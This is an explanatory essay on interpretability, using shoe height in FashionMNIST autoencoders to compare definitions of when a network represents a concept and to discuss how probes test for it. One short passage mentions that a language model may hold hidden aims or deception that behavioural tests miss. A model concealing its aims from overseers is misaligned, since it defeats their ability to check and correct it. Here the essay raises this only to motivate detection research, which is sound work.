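# When a human concept is present in a neural network, and how to find the same concept in another model

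## What are a latent space, an autoencoder and a concept?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of it concerns concepts, such as the height and brightness that a person can judge from a photograph of a shoe. A network trained on thousands of such photographs may or may not compute something that corresponds to height. Its designers do not know which, because they choose only the training procedure, which then sets the network's internal numbers. Researchers also ask whether someone who has located height in one network can use that knowledge to locate it in another.

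### From a photograph to a point

FashionMNIST is convenient for such questions because its pictures are small and plentiful. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced the dataset, which comes from the catalogue of the online shop Zalando. It has 70,000 greyscale pictures, 7,000 from each of ten categories, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Three of the categories are footwear: sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

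Two preparation steps affect what height and brightness mean for these shoes. Xiao and colleagues shrank every picture until its longest edge was 28 pixels. A shoe that is longer than it is tall therefore comes out 28 pixels long whatever its real size, so its height in pixels measures its height relative to its length, not its actual height. They also swapped light and dark, so a bright shoe in FashionMNIST was dark in the shop's photograph.

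A neural network receives such a picture as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and processes it in stages called layers. A layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and passes each total through a fixed curve. The results form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, write the output of one such layer as h = tanh(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Their network for pictures of handwritten digits, which are the same size, used this kind of layer to turn 784 pixel values into 500 numbers, and a further layer to turn those into a shorter list. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly with each batch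 of pictures to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing its job.

Two numbers can mark a point on a map, and three can mark a point in a room. The formulas for distance and angle also work for lists of 20 or 500 numbers, so we can treat the list that a layer produces for a given picture as a point. This point is the network's state at that layer, and the latent space is the set of all states that could occur there. In a plain stack of layers, the later layers compute their output from this point alone. If a tall shoe and a low shoe produce exactly the same point, the rest of the network cannot treat them differently.

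### Autoencoders and their noisy relatives

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after compressing it. The first half, the encoder, turns the 784 pixel values into a short list of numbers, say 20, called the code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into 784 pixel values. The loss is the reconstruction error, which compares the output picture with the input picture, so training needs no labels. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is a loss of −x ln y − (1 − x) ln(1 − y) per pixel, where x is the true value and y is the decoder's. If the true pixel is white (x = 1), the loss is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 0.69 for an output of 0.5.

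Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise between the encoder and the decoder. For each picture, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the latent space, instead of one exact point. The decoder then receives μ + σε for each dimension, where ε is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

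The noise affects the layout of the latent space. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that noise blurs each picture's code into a small cloud. Neighbouring clouds overlap, so the decoder cannot always determine which picture a point came from. Confusing two pictures causes the least error when they look alike, so training tends to put similar pictures side by side. A small move through the latent space therefore usually changes the picture gradually, although Burgess and colleagues also found places in an ordinary VAE where a tiny step changed the picture abruptly.

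An encoder could defeat the noise by making every σ tiny and spreading the means far apart. The loss therefore has a second part, a penalty for codes that stray from the standard normal distribution. For one picture and one dimension the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the total adds this up over all the dimensions. Take a dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The formula gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats, a nat being a unit of information worth about 1.44 bits. Half a nat of that pays for the mean's distance from zero, and the remaining 0.32 pays for the narrow spread. Now take μ = 0 and σ = 1. The formula gives ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0), which is 0.

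A dimension incurs no penalty if it stays at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture, but then the decoder receives only noise from it, with no information about the picture. Any other setting incurs a penalty, so a dimension is worth using only if the information it carries reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty, on average over the data. Once a few dimensions encode the large differences between pictures, the others often can't reduce the error enough, and training leaves them at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with 20 dimensions can therefore end up using only a handful.

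Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) saw the effect with handwritten digits in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*. A VAE with 10 dimensions used all 10, and one with 128 used only about 11. In *Exemplar VAE* (2020), a plain VAE with 40 dimensions used about 24 of them on handwritten digits and 26 on FashionMNIST. There, a dimension counted as used if its mean had a variance above 0.01 across the pictures. The number of dimensions used depends on the network as well as the data, and a heavier weight on the penalty lowers it, so 11 can't be taken as the true number of ways in which digits vary.

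The encoder's output for an "unused" dimension can still contain information about the input, but not in a form the decoder can use. Clapham and colleagues trained a 128-dimensional VAE on simple white shapes that varied in position, size and rotation, and 118 of its dimensions went unused. From the means of those 118 dimensions alone, a simple classifier could still identify the shape 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the differences between the means were tiny, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers used the noisy codes for those dimensions, which are what the decoder receives.

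### Directions and readout vectors

Suppose that a latent space has two dimensions, z₁ and z₂, and that the height of the shoe in pixels is 2z₁ + z₂ + 10. Apart from the constant 10, this function is linear, because it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number and adds the results. At the point (1, 3) the shoe is 15 pixels tall. The multipliers, (2, 1), form the readout vector for height. The change in height produced by a move is the dot product of the move and the readout vector, which is found by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The move (1, 0) makes the shoe 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 pixels taller.

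A direction is a vector along which somebody moves a state in order to change a concept. In the example, height has only one readout vector but any number of directions. The move (0, 2) adds 2 pixels of height, as (1, 0) does, but it ends at a different point, where the decoder may produce a rather different shoe. The move (1, −2) doesn't change height. Moving along the readout vector, by (2, 1), adds 5 pixels, which is more than any other move of the same length adds.

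Real decoders are not linear. If height were z₁² + 10, a step of 0.1 along the first dimension would add about 0.2 pixels at z₁ = 1 and about 0.6 at z₁ = 3. The readout vector then changes from point to point and predicts only the effect of small moves. Many researchers nevertheless assume that one vector per concept is good enough everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as the linear representation hypothesis, under which adding the vector to a state strengthens the concept and the dot product of the same vector with a state measures it. The survey describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

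A concept also doesn't have to line up with one of the coordinates. Burgess and colleagues trained two VAEs on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four dimensions, so someone inspecting it one dimension at a time would not have found "horizontal position" in any one of them. The other VAE, trained with the penalty multiplied by 150, used two dimensions.

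### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a different purpose from an ordinary one. It is a second network that takes another model's internal states as input and learns to rebuild them. Its middle layer is wider than its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's is narrower. It might turn a state of 500 numbers into a code of 4,000, of which all but a few are zero for any given input. Each of the 4,000 positions in the code is called a feature.

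The training loss again has two parts. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, these are the squared error of the rebuilt state and a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values in the code. The penalty pushes most of the code towards zero. However, the sparse autoencoder could lower the penalty without switching any feature off, by shrinking every feature and enlarging the decoder's weights to match. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each feature's vector in the decoder. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also describe a more direct variant that keeps the k largest values in the code and sets the others to zero.

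Sparse autoencoders are this wide because a single number in a network's state often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers hope that, with thousands of features available and only a few active at a time, each feature will correspond to one thing a person can name. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is typically zero for most inputs and active for some, whereas a VAE's unused dimensions are idle for every picture.

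### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property that a person can name and that takes different values across the data, such as the height or brightness of a shoe. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. Zhang and colleagues, who complain that hardly anyone defines the term formally, treat a concept as a set of data points. This is close to the first definition, because "tall shoe" picks out a set of pictures and height determines which pictures belong to it.

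A concept differs from a rule that stays constant across the data. In a film of a bouncing ball, the ball's speed is a concept, while the law that governs the bounce is a rule. FashionMNIST has rules too, for instance that the product always sits in the middle of a dark canvas. A decoder trained on it will reproduce that arrangement, so the information must be somewhere in its weights. But methods that look for differences between states cannot find this rule, because the data contain no shoes in corners and so provide no state to compare with that of a centred shoe.

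Concepts also differ in how much of the picture depends on them. A taller shoe has extra bright pixels in a definite place, and if the decoder gets the height wrong, each of those pixels adds to the reconstruction error. Two shoes may differ in formality by only a little stitching or the shape of a toe, which is a few pixels at this resolution. Judging formality also draws on knowledge of offices and weddings that product photographs don't contain. An autoencoder is trained only to reproduce pixels, so one would expect it to encode height well before formality.

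There is some evidence for this kind of ordering. Burgess and colleagues used the white shapes on black and gave a simplified model each shape's true position, size, type and rotation. They limited how much information the model could pass to its decoder, then raised the limit during training. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only position. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. They attribute this order to the model first encoding whatever most reduces pixel error, since drawing a shape in the wrong place gets nearly all of its pixels wrong.

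Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a related problem in photographs. They trained one classifier on the patterns that account for most of the variation in pixels (90%) and another on patterns that account for little of it (20%). The first named the object correctly 45% of the time, and the second 55%. A model trained to reconstruct pictures learns the high-variation patterns first, so its pictures can look good even when it has learned little of what people would use to recognise the object.

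The result applies only partly to FashionMNIST. Balestriero and LeCun also report that for pictures without a background, much the same patterns are useful for reconstruction and recognition, and FashionMNIST pictures have essentially no background. An autoencoder might also encode formality indirectly, because sneakers are generally less formal than ankle boots and the two differ clearly in their pixels. Training probably does little to make an autoencoder encode formality as such, but its codes may still contain some trace of it.

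### Why anyone wants to find one

Finding a concept such as deception in a large language model would be more useful than measuring shoes. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that a model may have aims that do not show in its outputs. Somebody who could find a named concept inside the model could read its value while the model runs, and perhaps change it.

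Searching a large model directly for a concept is hard, and it may be easier to start with a small autoencoder. It uses few dimensions, and a person can move a state and look at the pictures that come out. After finding the concept there, the next step would be to look for its counterpart in a bigger model trained on the same data, as a group of researchers tried to do in 2022 with shoe height in two VAEs. This works only if the bigger model has a counterpart and somebody can recognise it. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that successfully steers one model may not transfer to another.

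## What would it mean for a concept to be present in a network?

The group that looked for shoe height in 2022 defined a concept as present in a model if the concept has a concept identifier, a function that takes a latent state and returns the value of the concept. For an autoencoder whose codes have 20 numbers, the identifier for shoe height would take those 20 numbers and return a height in pixels.

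They illustrated the idea with a toy world, a row of ten cells where a red circle and some blue circles move. One model of this world stores three numbers: two positions and the direction in which the blue circles are moving, 1 for right and −1 for left. The identifier for blue's direction returns the third number. Another model stores one number per cell, with a 4 or 5 where a blue circle is moving right and a 2 or 3 where it is moving left. No fixed cell holds the direction, so the identifier scans the row and returns 1 if it finds a 4 or 5, and −1 if it finds a 2 or 3. Both models contain the concept by this definition. That seems right, since it shouldn't matter where in its state a model keeps the information.

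Philosophers of mind distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is whatever carries it, such as a pattern of activity in a layer, and its content, which is what it stands for. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, gives examples of the word "feature" being used for both, sometimes within one paper, so that features are things that weights connect and also the eyes and whiskers of a cat. Shoe height is a content, and a direction in latent space might be its vehicle. An identifier links the two, but people disagree about what sort of link is enough.

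### Why an identifier is not enough

Suppose that an encoder e never sends two different pictures to the same latent state. Anyone who knows e can then work back from a state z to the picture it came from, e⁻¹(z). Let c(x) be the height of the shoe in picture x, and define

g(z) = c(e⁻¹(z))

For every picture x, g(e(x)) = c(x), so g is an identifier for height. The argument doesn't depend on any fact about height, so an encoder that loses no information has an identifier for every property the picture determines. This includes whether the number of bright pixels is odd or even, which nobody would expect an autoencoder to have learned.

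The raw pixels also pass, because an encoder that leaves the picture unchanged loses no information. The identifier for height is then a few lines of code that count the rows containing a pixel brighter than a chosen threshold. Even in a network that has learned a great deal about shoes, no layer can do better than the pixels by this standard, because processing can preserve or destroy the information in an input but can't add any. People who ask whether a network has learned a concept therefore presumably mean something other than this standard.

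Even an untrained encoder with random weights will almost certainly map different pictures to different points, though the points may be very close together. A list that pairs each point with the correct height is then an identifier for all of FashionMNIST, but it gives no answer for a new picture. A reasonable definition must at least require the identifier to work on pictures that weren't used to build it.

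The definition excludes some encoders. For example, one that maps a tall shoe and a low shoe to the same point has no identifier for height. Having an identifier therefore seems to be a necessary but weak condition for a concept to be present.

One repair is to limit how complicated the identifier may be. If it has to be linear, for example, the pixels no longer pass. A shoe is just as tall in a picture x as in a copy at half brightness, so a linear identifier w·x + b must satisfy w·x + b = ½w·x + b. Then w·x = 0, and the identifier returns b for every shoe. FashionMNIST doesn't include a dimmed copy of each shoe, and its products are all centred, so a linear function of its pixels may still come fairly close. In a code where height is 2z₁ + z₂ + 10, a linear identifier is exact. However, the limit can exclude too much. If height is z₁² + 10, a linear identifier fails, although a decoder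 might use z₁ to draw every shoe at exactly the right height.

The same problem arises for whole algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a theorem about alignment maps, which match a network's states to an algorithm's variables. According to the theorem, if any function can serve as the map, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm for its task.

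The other fix is to require more than existence, usually that the network also use the information in some way. Most work that takes this approach is about when a state "represents" something, which is a stricter way of asking whether a concept is present.

### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues sort the definitions into three levels without ranking them. The researchers come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, where people use the word "representation" quite differently.

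At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, and any non-constant function of the data counts. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the concept. If half the shoes are tall and half are low, there is one bit of uncertainty about height. If the code lets us guess correctly 90% of the time for both kinds, about 0.47 bits remain, so the code carries 0.53 bits about height. A code that let us guess correctly 51% of the time would carry almost no information about height, but it would still count as representing it.

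Machine-learning researchers often use the word in this sense because it lets them study the mathematical properties of a hidden layer without first arguing about whether the layer represents anything. But it gives them no way to tell which of several correlated concepts the layer represents. Ankle boots are taller than sneakers, so a code that carries information about height also carries information about whether a shoe is an ankle boot, and at Level 1 it represents both. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age with no mind or machine involved. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable without having any state whose role depends on being about that variable.

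Level 1 also cannot account for error, because a correlation between two things provides no standard by which one could be wrong about the other. Suppose that the encoder gives a strappy sandal the code it normally gives to boots 20 pixels tall, and the decoder draws a boot. The code still carries accurate information about whether the picture shows a tall boot or a sandal of that sort. We could call it wrong if we compared it with height instead, but Level 1 offers no reason to do so. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this point to distinguish representation, which may be false, from information, which is always true. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* traces the problem back 150 years to the philosopher Brentano.

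At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or come in a format that something could use. The texture of a maze's walls is normally useless to a rat looking for food, even if one could easily read it from the rat's brain. The signals leaving a person's retina carry very useful information about which object the person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Researchers often treat linear readability as the test of a usable format. Shoe height is useful to an autoencoder because getting it wrong increases reconstruction error, but whether it is in a usable format depends on the code.

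Level 2 helps explain why a network has several layers. Later layers can't add information, but they can let a simple function extract information that previously required a complicated one. Level 2 also allows for error. If the job is to reproduce the shoe, coding a sandal as a boot is a mistake, just as it would be for a brain area that detects faces to respond to an electrical outlet. A reader of limited power can also misjudge borderline cases that a more powerful one would get right.

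Whether a concept counts as present in a network depends on assumptions about the goal and about who or what reads the network's states. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its original contents only for people who have the key. An autoencoder's states have at least two possible readers, its own decoder and a researcher with a probe, which is a tool trained on labelled examples to identify a concept. A probe may extract height perfectly from states even when the decoder doesn't use that information. Barez and colleagues describe many probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that produced an extensive catalogue of the information in networks' states, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

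At Level 3, a state represents height only if the system uses it, so that changing the state changes what happens downstream. Level 3 can therefore support an explanation of how a network does work, rather than just how it might work, as at Level 2. It also lets us trace errors to the states that cause them and recognize when a system misuses a state that carries correct information. For example, a person wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object because later stages misuse the visual system's information about where the object is, even though that information is still good. Similarly, a decoder could draw boots too short from a code that has their height right.

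Level 3 has problems too. Causes are hard to establish, particularly in brains, and knowing that a state has effects doesn't settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Level 3 also excludes information that a system holds but doesn't yet use, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by its sound and will understand only later. This would be a serious omission for anyone who wants to know what a network could do after a little more training.

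At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which they used in their published work. Some people chose a higher level for their thinking than for their published work, and nobody chose a lower one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers who care about whether a network uses a representation are publishing evidence for a weaker claim.

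### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns ideas like these into tests. She divides a system into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal state, and a decoder, which turns that state into an output. She had language models in mind, but an autoencoder fits the scheme exactly. On her account, the states represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

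Information is the easiest to test. The test is whether a probe can predict the property well on inputs it wasn't trained on. This requirement alone rules out the list of 70,000 heights.

To test whether a system uses information about a property, one changes a state so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the system was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the change brings both to 50%, the model was probably using the fact that the subject is singular. If "was" becomes the most likely word instead, the change has damaged something else. For shoe height, the position of the top of the shoe should become uncertain in the decoder's output, while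 the toe and the sole stay as they were. If the whole picture degrades, the change has destroyed more than the information about height.

To test for misrepresentation, one starts with an input that the system handles badly and changes the system's state so that the probes read closer to the true value. For example, a decoder might draw an 18-pixel boot only 15 pixels tall, while the probes also read 15. If changing the code until the probes read 18 makes the drawn boot taller and lowers the reconstruction error, the original code misrepresented the boot's height. A code that carries no information about height doesn't misrepresent it, because it doesn't represent height at all.

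Nobody can carry out these tests in full, because they cover every probe that could plausibly stand in for the decoder's own way of reading a state, and every other property that the change should leave alone. Harding suggests using only linear probes, as small as will work, training several of them, and controlling for other properties that might explain the behaviour. The evidence that a state represents something then comes in degrees. Some properties may also go together so closely that no experiment can change one without the other. In some of these cases, she thinks, there may be no fact about which one the states represent. Height and being an ankle boot could be such a pair in a model that had seen only boots and sneakers.

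Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, later identified a further difficulty with the misrepresentation criterion. Suppose that a state tracks height for every shoe except one sandal. We could say that it represents height but misrepresents the sandal. We could also say that it represents "height, except for this sandal", which fits the network better but means that the state is never wrong. To find any error, we have to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference may be justified because simpler descriptions are probably better at predicting what a network will do with new inputs. I have found no better defence in this literature. It implies that a claim that a network represents height should come with predictions about shoes that nobody has tried yet.

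### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of Harding's account but objects to two parts of it. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that is robust to small changes in circumstances; and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Without the last condition, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but that information plays no role in how people use the map to navigate.

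One objection is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. If we say only that a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, we miss that it also helps explain how they get between any other two points in the city. The dispute makes little difference for an autoencoder, whose only task is reconstructing pictures. It matters more for a language model, or for claims that two models trained for different purposes share a concept.

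The other objection is to the misrepresentation criterion, which Harding included so that representation would explain success and misrepresentation would explain failure. But someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. An autoencoder could fail in the first way if its decoder reconstructed a low shoe from every code for a tall one, even though the codes had the height right.

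These examples are evidence against Harding's test more than against her criterion. The highway map misrepresents the side streets, so misrepresentation is possible. The test would miss it, because correcting the side streets wouldn't improve this driver's journeys. Harding herself writes that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse.

### Coactivation and functional role

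Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a shorter test. A part of a model represents a concept if it coactivates with instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. For instance, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the model adds, and without it the model could no longer do sums it used to get right. For height, which comes in degrees, "coactivates" would have to mean that the part's activity varies with height. The test is close to Harding's criteria of information and use, but it omits misrepresentation.

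Freiesleben applies this test to network dissection, a method for matching single units in image classifiers with concepts. The method compares the region of a picture where a unit responds most strongly with the region that people have labelled, and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. The best examples scored only about 30%, and 4% was enough for a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, performance on the relevant class fell by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Single units therefore do poorly on coactivation and worse on functional role. A direction across many units could still pass the test, and Freiesleben concludes only that networks probably don't store human concepts in individual units.

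### Human concepts and other ones

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, count the belief that networks accidentally learn human concepts among the misconceptions of explainable AI. Some common training methods, such as randomly switching units off, push a network to spread information over many units. Removing a unit that responds to wings often makes little difference to a bird classifier's predictions. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many tasks, whereas a classifier has a single task and can often do it using shortcuts.

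The points about spreading and wings are again about single units. The point about communication is more general, but it is stronger for some concepts than for others. An autoencoder, for example, encodes shoe height because this reduces its reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with communication. Freiesleben also thinks that generative models are more promising places to look for concepts than classifiers, since generating takes a richer stock of concepts.

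A network may also have concepts that people have no name for. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so shoe height is a human concept. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might rely on their shapes or on shoelaces, but it might also rely on fine textures that are typical of sweaters and that people ignore. Adversarial examples provide some evidence for this. For instance, a classifier may label a picture of a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Some of the patterns that mislead the classifier seem to be ones that help it with ordinary pictures. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones, and Freiesleben and König doubt whether people will ever understand them.

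A good match with a human concept can mislead. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that where a person sees a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. An identifier for "plane" would then work on the available pictures but misdescribe what the network computes. Räz also says that some of what a network represents may be incomprehensible to humans.

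All of this is compatible with the 2022 group's view. They expected a local concept such as shoe height to have some counterpart in their models' latent spaces. Those spaces also had regions that decoded to something half T-shirt and half trousers, and the group did not expect every such region to match a human idea.

### Shoe height in four cases

Four cases show where the definitions disagree. The first is the raw pixels of a picture, with no network. The second is an untrained encoder and decoder, both with random weights, so the decoder produces noise. In the other two cases, a trained encoder produces codes from which a linear function can recover a shoe's height. One decoder doesn't use this information and draws every shoe 12 pixels tall, while the other draws each shoe at the height in its code. A decoder could plausibly leave available information unused, as the idle dimensions in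 Clapham and colleagues' VAE showed.

Only the definitions that require a representation to be used distinguish the two trained cases. Yetman's conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a state that fails them might still represent height for some other reason. The verdicts on the pixels also depend on the pixels being merely stored in a file. If they are the input to a trained autoencoder, and we treat the whole autoencoder as their reader, there is a stronger case that they represent height, just as there is a stronger case that a retina represents objects for its owner.

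| Definition | Raw pixels | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder, decoder ignores height | Trained encoder, decoder uses height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any identifier exists | Yes | Yes, for a fixed set of pictures | Yes | Yes |
| A linear identifier exists | Not an exact one | Probably not an exact one | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1: information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 2: useful or usable | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Yes | Yes |
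| Baker and colleagues, Level 3: used | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harding: information, use, possible error | No | No | No, because there is no use | Yes |
| Yetman: four sufficient conditions | Not met | Not met | Not met, because height plays no causal role | Met |
| Freiesleben: coactivation and functional role | No | No | No, coactivation only | Yes |

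## How can one test whether a concept can be read from a network?

The standard test uses a probe. A researcher labels some inputs with the value of the concept, runs the network on them and records its state at one layer for each input. The researcher then fits the probe, a simple function from states to labels, on most of the inputs and scores it on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed.

For a yes/no concept, the simple function is usually a linear classifier, which puts a flat boundary between two groups of states. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a version for image networks. Researchers feed in pictures with stripes and pictures without, fit the boundary, and keep the vector perpendicular to it as the network's vector for stripes. For a concept that comes in degrees, such as height, linear regression replaces the classifier.

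Accuracy can be a misleading score when a concept is rare. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, trained a network to predict which piece a chess player would move, then probed its hidden layers for whether White was in check. A linear probe was right 95% of the time, but White was in check on only 4.7% of the boards, so a probe that always answered "no" would have done just as well. The linear probe's F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, was 0.09 out of 1.

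### Why a good score can mislead

A probe may score well by learning the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned that if a network's internal state loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They proposed checking for this with a control task. If the real task is to identify a word's part of speech, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 parts of speech at random and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. No network has learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

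On one layer of a language model called ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on parts of speech, but the linear probe had a selectivity (the difference between its two scores) of 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the other probe.

Here is the same comparison for shoes, with invented numbers. Half the shoes are tall, so guessing gives 50%. A large probe gets 92% on "is this shoe tall?" and 85% on the control, a selectivity of 7 points. A linear probe gets 88% and 55%, a selectivity of 33 points. The linear probe scores lower but provides better evidence, because it can hardly learn arbitrary labels, so most of its 88% must come from how the states are arranged. The large probe's 92% may come from the same arrangement, but a probe that can reach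 85% on arbitrary labels could have reached most of that score without it.

When a control task uses pictures, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs, such as a cluster of very similar shoes. In text, the same word appears in both the training and the test sentences, but each shoe picture appears only once. If every picture gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen pictures. Every probe then scores 50% on the control task, so even a probe that only memorises its training data looks selective.

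The other danger is that the probe reads a property that merely correlates with the concept. For example, a probe could do fairly well on height by recognising ankle boots. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict which states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe can learn only which positions succeed more often. All 50 real probes beat this control. Their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26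 in the other.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the control very unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different check, against a model with random weights, had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Even when a control's labels are random, the states may contain the information needed to learn them. Hewitt and Liang met this problem when comparing layers of ELMo. The second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.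 Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a baseline for probes in 2026. It seems safer for comparing probes on the same states than for comparing layers or networks.

### Usable information

One can also keep the same labels and change the probe's input. Training a probe on the raw pixels shows how much of the score can be reached without the network. If the probe is instead trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, its score shows how much comes from the architecture and the pictures, without any training of the network.

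There is a theory behind these comparisons. Mutual information takes no account of how hard a state is to read, so *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) restricts the reader to a chosen class of functions V, for instance the linear ones. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) that functions in V can reach on the concept Y without seeing the state. Let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest they can reach when they see the state R. The usable information is

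I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every function, this measure equals mutual information, and *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that all lossless recodings of a state are then equally useful. If V is restricted, processing can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. The measure therefore quantifies the "usable format" that Baker and colleagues require at Level 2.

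For height, with linear functions and squared error, usable information becomes the familiar R² of regression:

R² = 1 − Var(Y − Ŷ) / Var(Y)

where Ŷ is the probe's prediction. If shoe heights have a variance of 16 and the probe's errors have a variance of 4, R² is 0.75.

To find out what a network adds to its input, one can give the probe both and subtract the score for the input alone. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) does this to measure how much text helps with a forecast made from a time series. For shoes, the quantity would be R²(pixels and code) − R²(pixels). It has a blind spot. Suppose that the encoder is linear, so that z = Ax. Any linear function of pixels and code together can then be rewritten as a function of the pixels alone:

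w·x + v·z = (w + Aᵀv)·x

A linear encoder therefore adds nothing by this measure, however accurately a probe reads height from its code. It may still have kept the height of every shoe while reducing each image from 784 numbers to 20. The comparison with pixels tests whether the network made height easier to read, not whether it kept height.

### How powerful a probe, and how many labels?

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting a probe's power. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

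More recent comparisons suggest that using only linear probes often makes little difference to performance. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes language models for signs of common misconceptions, found no gain from a two-layer probe over a linear one. *SwordBench* (2026) found no significant difference between its best linear probes and much more flexible ones on concepts in image models. One exception is Allen's chess network, where a convolutional probe raised the F1 score for "White has enough material to win" from 0.001 to 0.13, which is still poor.

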